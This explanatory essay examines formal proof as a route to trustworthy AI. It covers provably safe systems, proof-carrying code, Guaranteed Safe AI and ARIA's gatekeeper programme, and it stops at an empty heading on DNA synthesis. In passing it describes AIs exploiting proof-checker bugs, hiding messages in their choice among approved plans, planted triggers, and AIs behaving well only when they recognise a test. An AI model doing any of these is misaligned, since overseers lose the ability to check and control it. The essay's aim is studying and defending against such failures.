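# The case for formal proof as a route to trustworthy AI reasoning

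## Why a proof can be trusted without trusting its author: the argument up to 2023

A formal proof is written in a fully precise language, so that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians use formal proofs to settle doubts about long arguments, and engineers use them to show that a chip or a piece of software behaves as intended. Some AI safety researchers argue that once AI systems reason better than the people who supervise them, those people need not follow the reasoning. They could instead demand a proof with each program, design or action, and let a simple checking program accept or reject the proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Tegmark and the computer scientist Omohundro, gave the argument its best-known form. A year later, a larger group built it into a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI.

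The argument starts from the limits of ordinary oversight. A supervisor can read an AI's reasoning or test its output, but the reasoning may be too long or too hard to follow, and tests cover only some cases. A program that sorts ten 32-bit numbers has 2^320 possible inputs, about 10^96. If it fails only when the first number has one particular value, a random test has about one chance in four billion of exposing the fault. Software engineers can accept this risk because accidental faults are seldom so hard to find, but an author cleverer than the testers could hide one on purpose.

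### What a checked proof establishes

Suppose an AI system supplies a program for sorting lists of numbers. Before anyone can prove anything about the program, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The specification should require that no number in the output is larger than a number after it, and that each number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. If the second condition required only that every number in one list occur somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

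Suppose a program sorts a list by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest, and then inserting the number in front of the first item that is not smaller. The proof that it works needs two facts about the inserting step: it keeps an ordered list in order, and it adds the number without losing any others. The program handles the empty list correctly. If it correctly sorts every list of some length, the two facts show that it also correctly sorts every list one item longer. This proves, without running the program, that it sorts lists of every length.

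People write such arguments for a machine in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Isabelle. Much of a proof assistant exists for convenience, such as filling in routine steps and keeping a library of earlier results. Mistakes in those parts do no harm, because the finished proof still has to pass the proof checker. This small program, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules of the logic.

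A checked proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the sorting program, this includes the checker, the axioms, the definition of "in order" and the specification. It also includes a model of the system, here the assumption that the compiler and processor carry out the program as the programming language defines it. The proof covers only what the specification states. A program that sorts the list and also sends a copy to a stranger meets the specification above. So does a program that tries one ordering after another until it finds the right one, which may take 2.4 × 10^18 attempts for twenty items.

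A specification that requires too little is more dangerous than one that requires too much. If it requires too much, the proof fails and exposes the mistake, but a proof can pass when the specification is too weak, like the one satisfied by the empty list. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a harmless example, a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will pass. Reading a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups, a 2026 result, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in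 the classification.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. An alphabet of two symbols gives 2^n strings of length n. Finding a proof means searching through these possibilities, while checking one means going through a single string. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a proof language with very simple rules, that has about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It can check any proof in standard set theory, which suffices for nearly all of mathematics. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. A person can read the checker's code in an afternoon, and its verdict does not depend on who or what produced the proof.

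In 2023 the obstacle was finding proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over this work, partly because a proof is easier to find in parts. If a prover can split a proof of length 2n into two parts of length n, the search shrinks from 2^(2n) candidates to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 50, that is a drop from about 10^30 to about 2 × 10^15. They thought language models could propose the intermediate goals, much as a mathematician sketches a proof before filling it in. They also pointed to a system from Meta that by 2022 proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems.

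Checking a proof takes little computation relative to its length, but a very long proof can still require a powerful machine. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile the 13 million lines of AI-written Lean that Anthropic produced for Fermat's Last Theorem. Its author ran out of memory at first, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The other concerns the checker. Lean's kernel is larger than the Metamath checker, and it has had faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a missing check in the program, not to a flaw in Lean's logic. An unrelated bug let the proof pass a slightly outdated version of an independent checker as well. The developers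 had a fix one hour after the report. Weeks later, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models reported another fault, and an OpenAI agent built two exploits from it.

An AI that can search for proofs can evidently also search for holes in the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* accordingly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that people write the theorem statement themselves in a trusted environment, build the proof in a sandbox and recheck it with independent checkers. Even then, the user relies on the logic, the sandbox, the checkers not all sharing a bug, and the statement meaning what it appears to mean. That is more to trust than 300 lines of code, but still far less than the mind of the prover.

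### Proof-carrying code

The idea of accepting an untrusted author's work because it comes with a proof is older than the worry about advanced AI. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to run other people's programs inside its core, where a faulty program can do great damage. In their scheme, which they called proof-carrying code, the operating system publishes a safety policy. The supplier attaches to the program a formal proof that the machine code obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program.

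Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) spelled out the mechanism. The supplier and the recipient each compute a logical formula, the verification condition, from the machine code and the policy. This formula can be proved only if the code obeys the policy. The supplier proves it. The recipient computes the formula from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it, so a proof about some other program is useless. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and if an altered package still passes, its code is still safe. The recipient therefore has to trust the checking program and the policy, but not the supplier, and needs no digital signature.

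Such a policy could be modest. In his worked example, Necula proved that a hand-optimised routine for adding up the numbers in a list reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns an integer, but the policy did not require that integer to be the sum.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the method from memory safety to anything dangerous an AI might do. First, AI would discover an algorithm or knowledge, usually by training a neural network. AI would then rewrite this as proof-carrying code. Finally, under a global industry standard, hardware and operating systems would run code only if its proof checks, and the specifications would get stricter as the risk grows. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware enforces the rules. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI. They also wanted to apply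 the same kind of control to physical devices such as drones and DNA synthesis machines, a part of the plan that was later heavily criticized.

In this scheme, humans keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out, and AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Lean's developers have since departed from the rule about the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so people can hold con-leche to the same standard as any other AI-written program, provided they trust the official kernel and the compiler.

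Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the deployed code would generally not be a neural network, a feature they themselves called controversial. They argued that networks are too messy inside to verify and that their great advantage is in learning. Once trained, a network is just one of many ways to execute an algorithm, and they argued that ordinary software could do the same work without losing speed. Either the AI would write the algorithm down as code, or a second AI would extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. They admitted that an AI might need to be as capable as a human before it could write down everything it knows, and some researchers think that will be too late.

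The evidence for extraction was thin. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described training a small network to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned the network into Python code, and the researchers then used Dafny, a language built for verification, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Tegmark called the demonstration a toy. People already have an algorithm for addition and can write its specification in one line, but nobody can write a one-line specification for most of what people ask of a language model.

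### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro subtitle their paper "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI at or above the human level across the board. Their argument for "only" rests on Gödel's completeness theorem: in first-order logic, a statement that holds in every structure satisfying the axioms has a proof from those axioms. A safety property with no proof therefore fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate the property. A powerful AI may find that way, and will use it if it is malicious.

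The theorem alone does not establish this claim. The structure in which the property fails may not be the real machine but another one that the axioms do not rule out, and an attacker cannot exploit a failure that occurs only there. If the machine is finite and the axioms describe exactly how each state leads to the next, anyone can in principle list every state it can reach and check for forbidden ones. If there are none, the finished list is a proof that the machine is safe. The claim that a safety property that holds has a proof is therefore right for a finite and fully described machine.

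But real computers have billions of bits of state, and even a machine with 300 bits, less than a line of text, has 2^300 possible states. That is about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms. A computer that examined 10^18 states per second would need some 10^54 times the present age of the universe to get through them.

A machine with a huge number of states can still have a short proof of safety. Suppose the 300 bits hold a counter that starts at zero and goes up by two. It runs through 2^299 values, but one line proves that it is never odd: zero is even, and adding two to an even number gives an even number. Verification engineers spend much of their time looking for such arguments. The completeness theorem does not guarantee that a given machine has one, and complexity theorists generally believe that for some machines every proof of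 safety is impractically long. A machine without a proof may be unsafe, which is the only case where an attacker gains something, or it may be safe for reasons that nobody has found or could ever write out.

On the strict reading, a cryptographic lock with a 256-bit key has a flaw in the completeness argument's sense, because one of the 2^256 possible guesses opens it. People rely on such locks anyway, because a lucky guess is extremely unlikely and nobody knows a shortcut. For nearly all practical ciphers, the absence of a shortcut is an unproved assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro cite cryptography as a model and list proofs of bounds on probability among their open problems, so they would presumably accept guarantees weaker than strict impossibility.

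A proof also applies only to the description of a machine, not to the machine itself. The Lean Language Reference records a small example. On computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an overflowing counter could corrupt the memory of Lean's kernel, and an attacker could extend the corruption into a proof of a falsehood. The rules of the logic were correct, but the program running them had stopped following them. The completeness argument does not address the general problem that a machine can depart from its description. Tegmark and Omohundro raise this problem in their appendix, where they call it a key challenge to bound the error made when one treats a physical device as a computation.

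The more careful claim in their abstract, that proof is the only path which guarantees control, still stands. They concede that a world could be safe without anyone having proved it, but people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile superintelligence could fake. Training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and an adversary will look for the cases that remain. This seems to be their best argument, and a low failure rate in tests offers little assurance against such an adversary. Yet if "guarantee" simply means "proof", the claim is close to true by definition. It also does not show that the necessary proofs can be obtained.

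### The objection from undecidability

Some critics argue that such proofs are impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, and safety is such a property. If a harmful instruction is added to the end of any program, the combined program causes the harm exactly when the original halts, so a universal safety test would solve the halting problem. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this that nobody can contain a superintelligence, assuming that it can run arbitrary programs.

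*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. Although no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Engineers study particular programs, and they can choose to write ones that are suited to proof. They can also build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme fits this reply well, because their hardware runs only programs that come with a valid proof. It never has to determine whether a program is safe, though it will reject some harmless ones.

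Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that full control of advanced AI is impossible, but he too grants that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. The disagreement is about whether people can build the AI they will want to use from verifiable parts, which computability theory does not answer. CSER itself warns that a program's consequences may be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone.

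More recently, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that no system can be accurate, be trusted and reason at human level all at once (*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, in the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, FORC). By their definitions, a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted by a group of people if each of them assumes that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem instance, the system solves that instance with some probability above zero.

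The proof uses a system A, whose task is to certify that programs always halt, to construct a new program G. G takes as input a program P and a record of a computation. It first checks whether the record shows a genuine run in which A examined P and certified it. If not, G stops at once. If so, G runs P on this same input and returns a different result from P's.

Anyone who trusts A can see that G always halts, because G runs P only when A has certified P, and A makes no mistakes. But A can never certify G. If it did, G could be given its own text and the record of that certification, and it would then have to return something different from what it returns, which is a contradiction. So A must answer "don't know" to a question that its users can settle with a proof of a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result from halting to never entering a harmful state, provided that A itself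 always halts and does nothing harmful. Training A to handle G fixes only that case, because the improved system has its own version of G that it can't certify.

Suppose an AI answers "safe" only when it has a proof that the checker accepts. If the axioms and the checker are sound, the AI is accurate, and people are unlikely to use it unless they trust it. The theorem then implies that the AI will abstain on some safe programs that its users can show to be safe by relying on their trust in it. It does not imply that the AI will ever approve an unsafe program, so the loss is in usefulness, and it is probably slight in ordinary work. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their results concern the worst case and that such a system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they add that programs that call the AI itself may not be far-fetched once AI is general-purpose.

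The limit is most likely to matter when someone uses a verifier to justify trust in that same verifier or its successor. For example, de Moura notes that the consistency proof for con-leche assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an assumption of this kind has to come from outside Lean.

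## Guaranteed Safe AI and ARIA's first plan, 2024

A proof about code doesn't cover the code's effects on the physical world. A program that controls a power station can meet its specification and still black out a city because its designers misjudged how the rest of the grid would respond. Ruling that out requires reasoning about the grid as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2023 proposal to include this kind of reasoning. The goal is a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world, such as a proof that the chance of a blackout stays below a stated figure. The paper's seventeen authors included Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

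Guaranteed Safe AI allows deployed systems to include a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as a separate component checks what the network does. The 2023 plan, by contrast, generally kept neural networks out of deployed systems.

### Why testing falls short

Before releasing a model, developers run standard tests and ask skilled people to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). These methods can expose faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. In the extreme case, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. Dalrymple (2024) adds in *Safeguarded AI* that users can embed a model in larger programs that call it repeatedly, so the conditions to test multiply even faster than the possible prompts.

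Testing can still give an estimate of the failure rate. According to the joint paper, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. With 95% confidence, one can claim only that the rate is below about three per million miles. A bigger problem is that conditions may change. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once those drivers get used to them. An AI that recognises the test environment could also behave well there and differently after release, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

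The paper draws a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The analogy is imperfect because that theory described the bridge itself, and nobody has a comparable theory of large neural networks. Guaranteed Safe AI is meant to work without one, by modelling the AI's surroundings and checking its actions against the model. This approach also rests on assumptions, but people have to write them down, so a regulator can challenge them.

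### The world model and the specification

A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to draft much of the model and people to audit it. They rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- At level 0 there is no explicit model, and at level 1 the model is itself a trained black box.
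- At levels 2 and 3 machine learning helps to build models of cause and effect. People test these against human-made models at level 2, and experts audit them in full at level 3.
- At level 4 the model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- At level 5 no model is necessary, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Every model is incomplete, so it has to represent what its builders do not know. Sometimes they can use probabilities. Where nobody can justify a probability, as with the choices of a particular person, the model can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the guarantee has to hold for each of them. The goal is a sound overapproximation, a model that may be imprecise but includes everything that can happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, gives the example of a model that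 predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That prediction is inexact, but it can be correct and may be enough for the proof. Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the settings that matter most.

Even small errors in a model add up. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model. The real system is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. One remedy is to approve the AI's actions only for a limited period, after which the AI needs a new approval or the system switches to a safe mode.

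The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Its levels range from 0, where there is no specification, to 7, where it encodes everything people want. Engineers routinely write formal rules for limited properties, such as that robots must not collide, which belong at level 3. A general rule against harm is much harder to write. In one example, Dalrymple requires a probability below one in ten thousand that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the AI, so it meets the specification even if it could have prevented a blackout and did not.

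That formula still leaves "harmed" undefined. Whether a chatbot's advice harms the person who follows it depends on countless facts about that person. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but an AI that plans well may find cases where the substitute does not match actual harm.

### From estimates to proof

The verifier is the component that certifies, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification or that the risk stays below a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish eleven levels:

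| Level | What the verifier does | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides no quantitative guarantee | No assurance |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised, then standardised, then generated at random from a template | Evidence about the cases tried |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 also using the system's internal states | Evidence from a harder search |
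| 6–7 | Estimates the risk by a method that would eventually cover every input; at level 7 it starts where failures seem likeliest | An estimate that converges on the truth, with no known deadline |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time | An estimate with a known margin |
| 9 | Establishes an upper bound on the probability of failure, which a full proof can bring down to zero | A bound that holds if the world model does |
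| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | A bound that people can check themselves |

The step from a converging estimate to a sound bound matters most when failures are rare. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a level 6 verifier that has sampled a million inputs at random will almost certainly have found no failures, so its estimate will be zero. More computation would eventually correct the estimate, but at any given moment the user cannot tell how far off it still is. A level 9 verifier might prove only that the risk is at most one in a million, which is a thousand times the true risk but is a limit people can rely on.

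Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They do not insist on level 10, because people can read the proof checker instead of the proof.

### The definition

The paper defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier (Definition 3.1). The world model covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs towards including too much. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

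A strict version of this fits in one line:

for every m in M: P_m(π violates φ) ≤ p

Here π is the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and φ is the specification. M is the set of admitted world models, P_m is the probability according to model m, and p is the stated bound. Dalrymple's formula is nearly the same, but it uses possible starting conditions of the environment in place of models.

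The words "for every" make the formula demanding. If p is 1%, and one model in the set predicts certain failure while all the others predict none, the system fails, however implausible that model is. But Definition 3.1 also permits a probability distribution over models. If the pessimistic model has a weight of 1%, the average risk is exactly 1%, and the system passes.

The formal definition in Appendix B is even looser. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the result must lie in "some permissible set". The formula above is the special case in which the number is the highest probability of a violation and the permissible set runs from 0 to p. The appendix uses a single world model instead of the formula's set of models, but that model may give several probability distributions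 for the same action, which serves the same purpose.

Appendix B does not repeat the requirement that the model cover all relevant effects, so a model in which no action causes harm would satisfy the appendix and make every AI look perfectly safe. Definition 3.1 excludes such a model, but it accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing. A system can therefore meet the definition without reaching the level that the paper requires for a strong guarantee.

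In every version, the guarantee concerns what the AI does, relative to a model of the world, and does not require a proof about the billions of weights in a large network. If the verifier establishes that each output is safe before it takes effect, the network can remain a black box, just as a proof can be checked without knowing who wrote it. The verifier can also certify a whole controller in advance. In Dalrymple's plan, developers would derive this controller network from a frontier model and retrain or compress it until it is easy to verify.

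An approved output can still carry information that the specification does not cover. If a thousand plans would all pass, an AI can hide a message of about ten bits in its choice among them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only supply it or decline. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, and for these the post proposes limiting how much information the choice can contain.

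### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

Certifying a controller in advance means covering every situation it might encounter. Checking one decision at a time is often easier. A gatekeeper, which lets an AI's output take effect only if the accompanying guarantee has been verified, can do this with the help of a simpler backup controller.

The numbers in this example are invented. A transmission line into a city must never carry more than 100 megawatts (MW). An AI adjusts the flow every five minutes, and demand can push the flow up to 3 MW above or below the plan in each interval. The backup controller starts gas generators in the city. They are expensive and take five minutes to start. The flow may rise by another 3 MW in that time, but it then falls by at least 5 MW per interval until it reaches about 60 MW, where the backup can hold it. The backup can therefore recover from any flow up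 to 97 MW.

At 12:00 the line carries 84 MW, and settings that the gatekeeper has already approved will add 4 MW by 12:05. In the worst case the flow will then be 91 MW. The AI now proposes settings for the next interval:

- **It proposes to add 2 MW.** The flow at 12:10 will be at most 96 MW. The backup could still recover from there, so the gatekeeper approves.
- **It proposes to add 4 MW.** The flow could reach 98 MW. That is within the line's limit, but if the backup then had to take over, the flow could rise to 101 MW while the generators started. The gatekeeper rejects the proposal and passes control to the backup at 12:05, when the flow is at most 91 MW.

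The gatekeeper has to check two steps ahead because the settings for the first step are already in effect while it checks. If it runs out of time, it treats the proposal as rejected. The proof of safety is an induction, like the one for the sorting program. The line starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and every approved proposal leads to another such state, so the backup can always take over in time, whatever the AI proposes.

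In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved a more general result, which Dalrymple's thesis cites as one possible design. In their scheme, even the backup controller can be an unverified black box. At each step it proposes a plan that begins with the AI's next command and is meant to keep the system safe indefinitely. A decision module checks the plan and stores it if it passes. If it fails, the module continues with the last plan that passed. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks in direct control caused a collision. With the checks in place, fifteen aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

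Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a decision module that rejects every command from the AI is safe if it starts with a safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the AI keeps full control if its commands always leave a way back to safety and both the backup and the decision module work as well as possible.

The check depends on an accurate model. Suppose demand on the invented grid can actually swing by 8 MW. If the line carries 96 MW when the backup takes over, the flow can reach 104 MW even though the gatekeeper calculated correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for observations that contradict the model and switching to the backup when one appears. This works if the first unexpected swing is mild, say 5 MW while the line is lightly loaded, but not if the first one overloads the line.

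### ARIA's programme as first designed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) appointed Dalrymple to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas. He published the first version of its thesis in February 2024, three months before the joint paper. The Next Web (2024) reported the programme's launch on 11 April. Its budget was £59 million over four years (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

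Dalrymple set each of the three technical areas against a common objection:

- **Scaffolding** would produce a language for world models, specifications and proofs, together with a proof checker, for use by experts who are not mathematicians. It addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety.
- **Machine Learning** would train AI to help write the models, to search for proofs and to control a complex system in simulation. The controller had to outperform uncertified rivals, in answer to the claim that provably safe AI could not compete.
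- **Applications** would get an organisation to run such a system in earnest, because sceptics expected the economy to adopt ordinary AI regardless.

AI would thus help build the gatekeeper that restrains AI. Dalrymple would use only systems of roughly human ability to draft models and specifications, and people would review every change. The proof search and the final controller could involve AI far beyond human level, because a formally verified checker would examine the result. This division makes sense because the checker would catch a wrong proof but not a wrong model, so the models need human auditors and an AI that is less able to deceive them.

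The scaffolding was to be open source, but the machine-learning work would take place in a single secure institution because Dalrymple thought success would make AI easier to misuse. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also make it meet a malicious one.

The intended applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating capacity in mobile networks. ARIA noted that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/3. Dalrymple looked for problems with well-understood science, limited chaos and an existing method to beat. By the end of the programme, he wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, potentially worth billions of pounds. These criteria leave out much of what people use AI for, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots.

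Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) relaxed the standard of proof. It extended the machine-learning work beyond sound bounds to include estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided that the system also searches for worst cases. This standard is level 7 on the joint paper's scale, one level below what the paper calls strong. The revision also made a backup controller an explicit part of the plan.

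Dalrymple's largest ambition was for the world's main AI powers to agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. He supported it with a simple model in which two players choose between unconstrained AI and AI with quantitative guarantees. Their best choice depends on how many years the restriction has to last and what share of unconstrained AI's value they can still earn during that time. He put the prevailing view at 30 years and 3%, which gives neither player a reason to cooperate. After a successful programme, he expected the true figures to be 10 years and about 17%. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann considered such an agreement less likely.

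With those figures the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. But a stag hunt has a second stable outcome, where both players race because neither gains by holding back alone. If the players think an accident is unlikely, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does.

A demonstration of gatekeepers could therefore make an agreement rational without ensuring that one is reached. The players would still need a reason to trust each other, and Dalrymple and colleagues thought the proofs could help. Rivals could check each other's certificates, much as the parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities.

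## Critics and defenders on proofs about the physical world, 2024 to 2026

A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. In an August 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody would soon build models good enough for strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, made a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but thinks its advocates claim too much. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework, and he turned down an offer to be a co-author.

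Nora Ammann and Omohundro, who both signed the paper, answered the critics. Ammann, who now leads ARIA's programme, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* in early 2025, and Omohundro replied to the talk in a long comment below her post.

### Symbols and the world

Dickson's main example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a faulty transistor in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk on a Mars mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so on these figures perfect software would have cut the failure rate to about 40%.

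Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. She proposes using sound overapproximations, like the model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This also answers Dickson's objection that physical models need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody will have soon for most AI threats. A multi-year project at Google, for example, had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

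Predicting a physical system exactly would need detailed data about its state, but proving a bound on its behaviour may need very little. If a pendulum starts at rest, at most ten centimetres above its lowest point, it will never swing more than ten centimetres above that point, and proving this doesn't require knowing where it is at any moment. The bound fails if someone pushes the pendulum, so the model has to include every push that could happen, and an adversary will look for one that it leaves out.

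In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous models of this kind are feasible. A vacuous model allows so many outcomes that nothing useful follows from it, like a forecast that the temperature will stay below a million degrees. An exchange under *Provably Safe AI*, a list of projects by Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber that shares its title with Tegmark's talk, shows how easily bounds become vacuous. Suppose a program computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but the simplest bounding method treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1.

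Omohundro, who offered this example, pointed out that splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bound. Ten pieces narrow it to between −0.1 and 0.1. But the same precision takes 100 pieces with two unknown quantities, and 10^20 with twenty. Better methods track how the quantities depend on each other. Another commenter replied that tracking every dependency takes exponential time, and that bounds already become very wide for tiny neural networks on toy tasks.

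Whether a useful bound exists therefore depends on the domain. Engineers find such bounds where few quantities matter and they interact in known ways, and Omohundro cites the design rules that chipmakers rely on. One of Ammann's examples is less helpful to her case. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, using three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber, and the robot can beat most humans. But she notes that the simulation has no certified error bound. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough for playing table tennis, but a guarantee needs a model that leaves nothing out.

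Hatfield-Dodds also thinks advocates undermine their own claim when they recommend monitoring a system for surprises. He considers monitoring an excellent idea, but one that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, so it makes sense to keep checking the model against observations. His objection to the name is stronger. Ammann writes that the approach does not promise 100% safety. One commenter who works on it sees it as a few imperfect layers of protection among others, which he thinks makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

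### Which threats can anyone model?

Dickson expects the most feared AI threats to be the hardest to model, because they involve people. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone would require knowing where the answer might end up. A user could post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose mind to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

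Ammann largely concedes this point. She excludes chatbots and, more generally, problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She is hopeful about well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, and about verified software and hardware for critical infrastructure, which would leave a hostile AI or person fewer weak points to attack. That would be valuable even if nothing had been proved about the attacker's own AI.

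It is also a smaller promise than many readers took from the original papers. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, and about the urgent need for rigorous guarantees on near-future AI when discussing why it matters. He admits these are often different advocates. He would welcome better software security but regards it as at most one part of a safety agenda. Another commenter gave a reason to rate security higher, which is that how carefully a company aligned its best model matters less if a state can steal it.

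The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected it to help find proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models and specifications. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying sciences, and he doubted that AI at the level of a human expert would be enough, even if it added several orders of magnitude more experts. Help on the necessary scale might come only from a superintelligence, which would be too late.

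Ammann replied that AI already helps people write programs and could similarly help with formal models, for instance by deriving surprising consequences of a model that expose a mistake in it. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, as both sides expected. That does not settle the disagreement, because proving theorems doesn't require measuring the physical world. A thousand times as many experts would surely speed up some of the modelling, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

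### DNA synthesis
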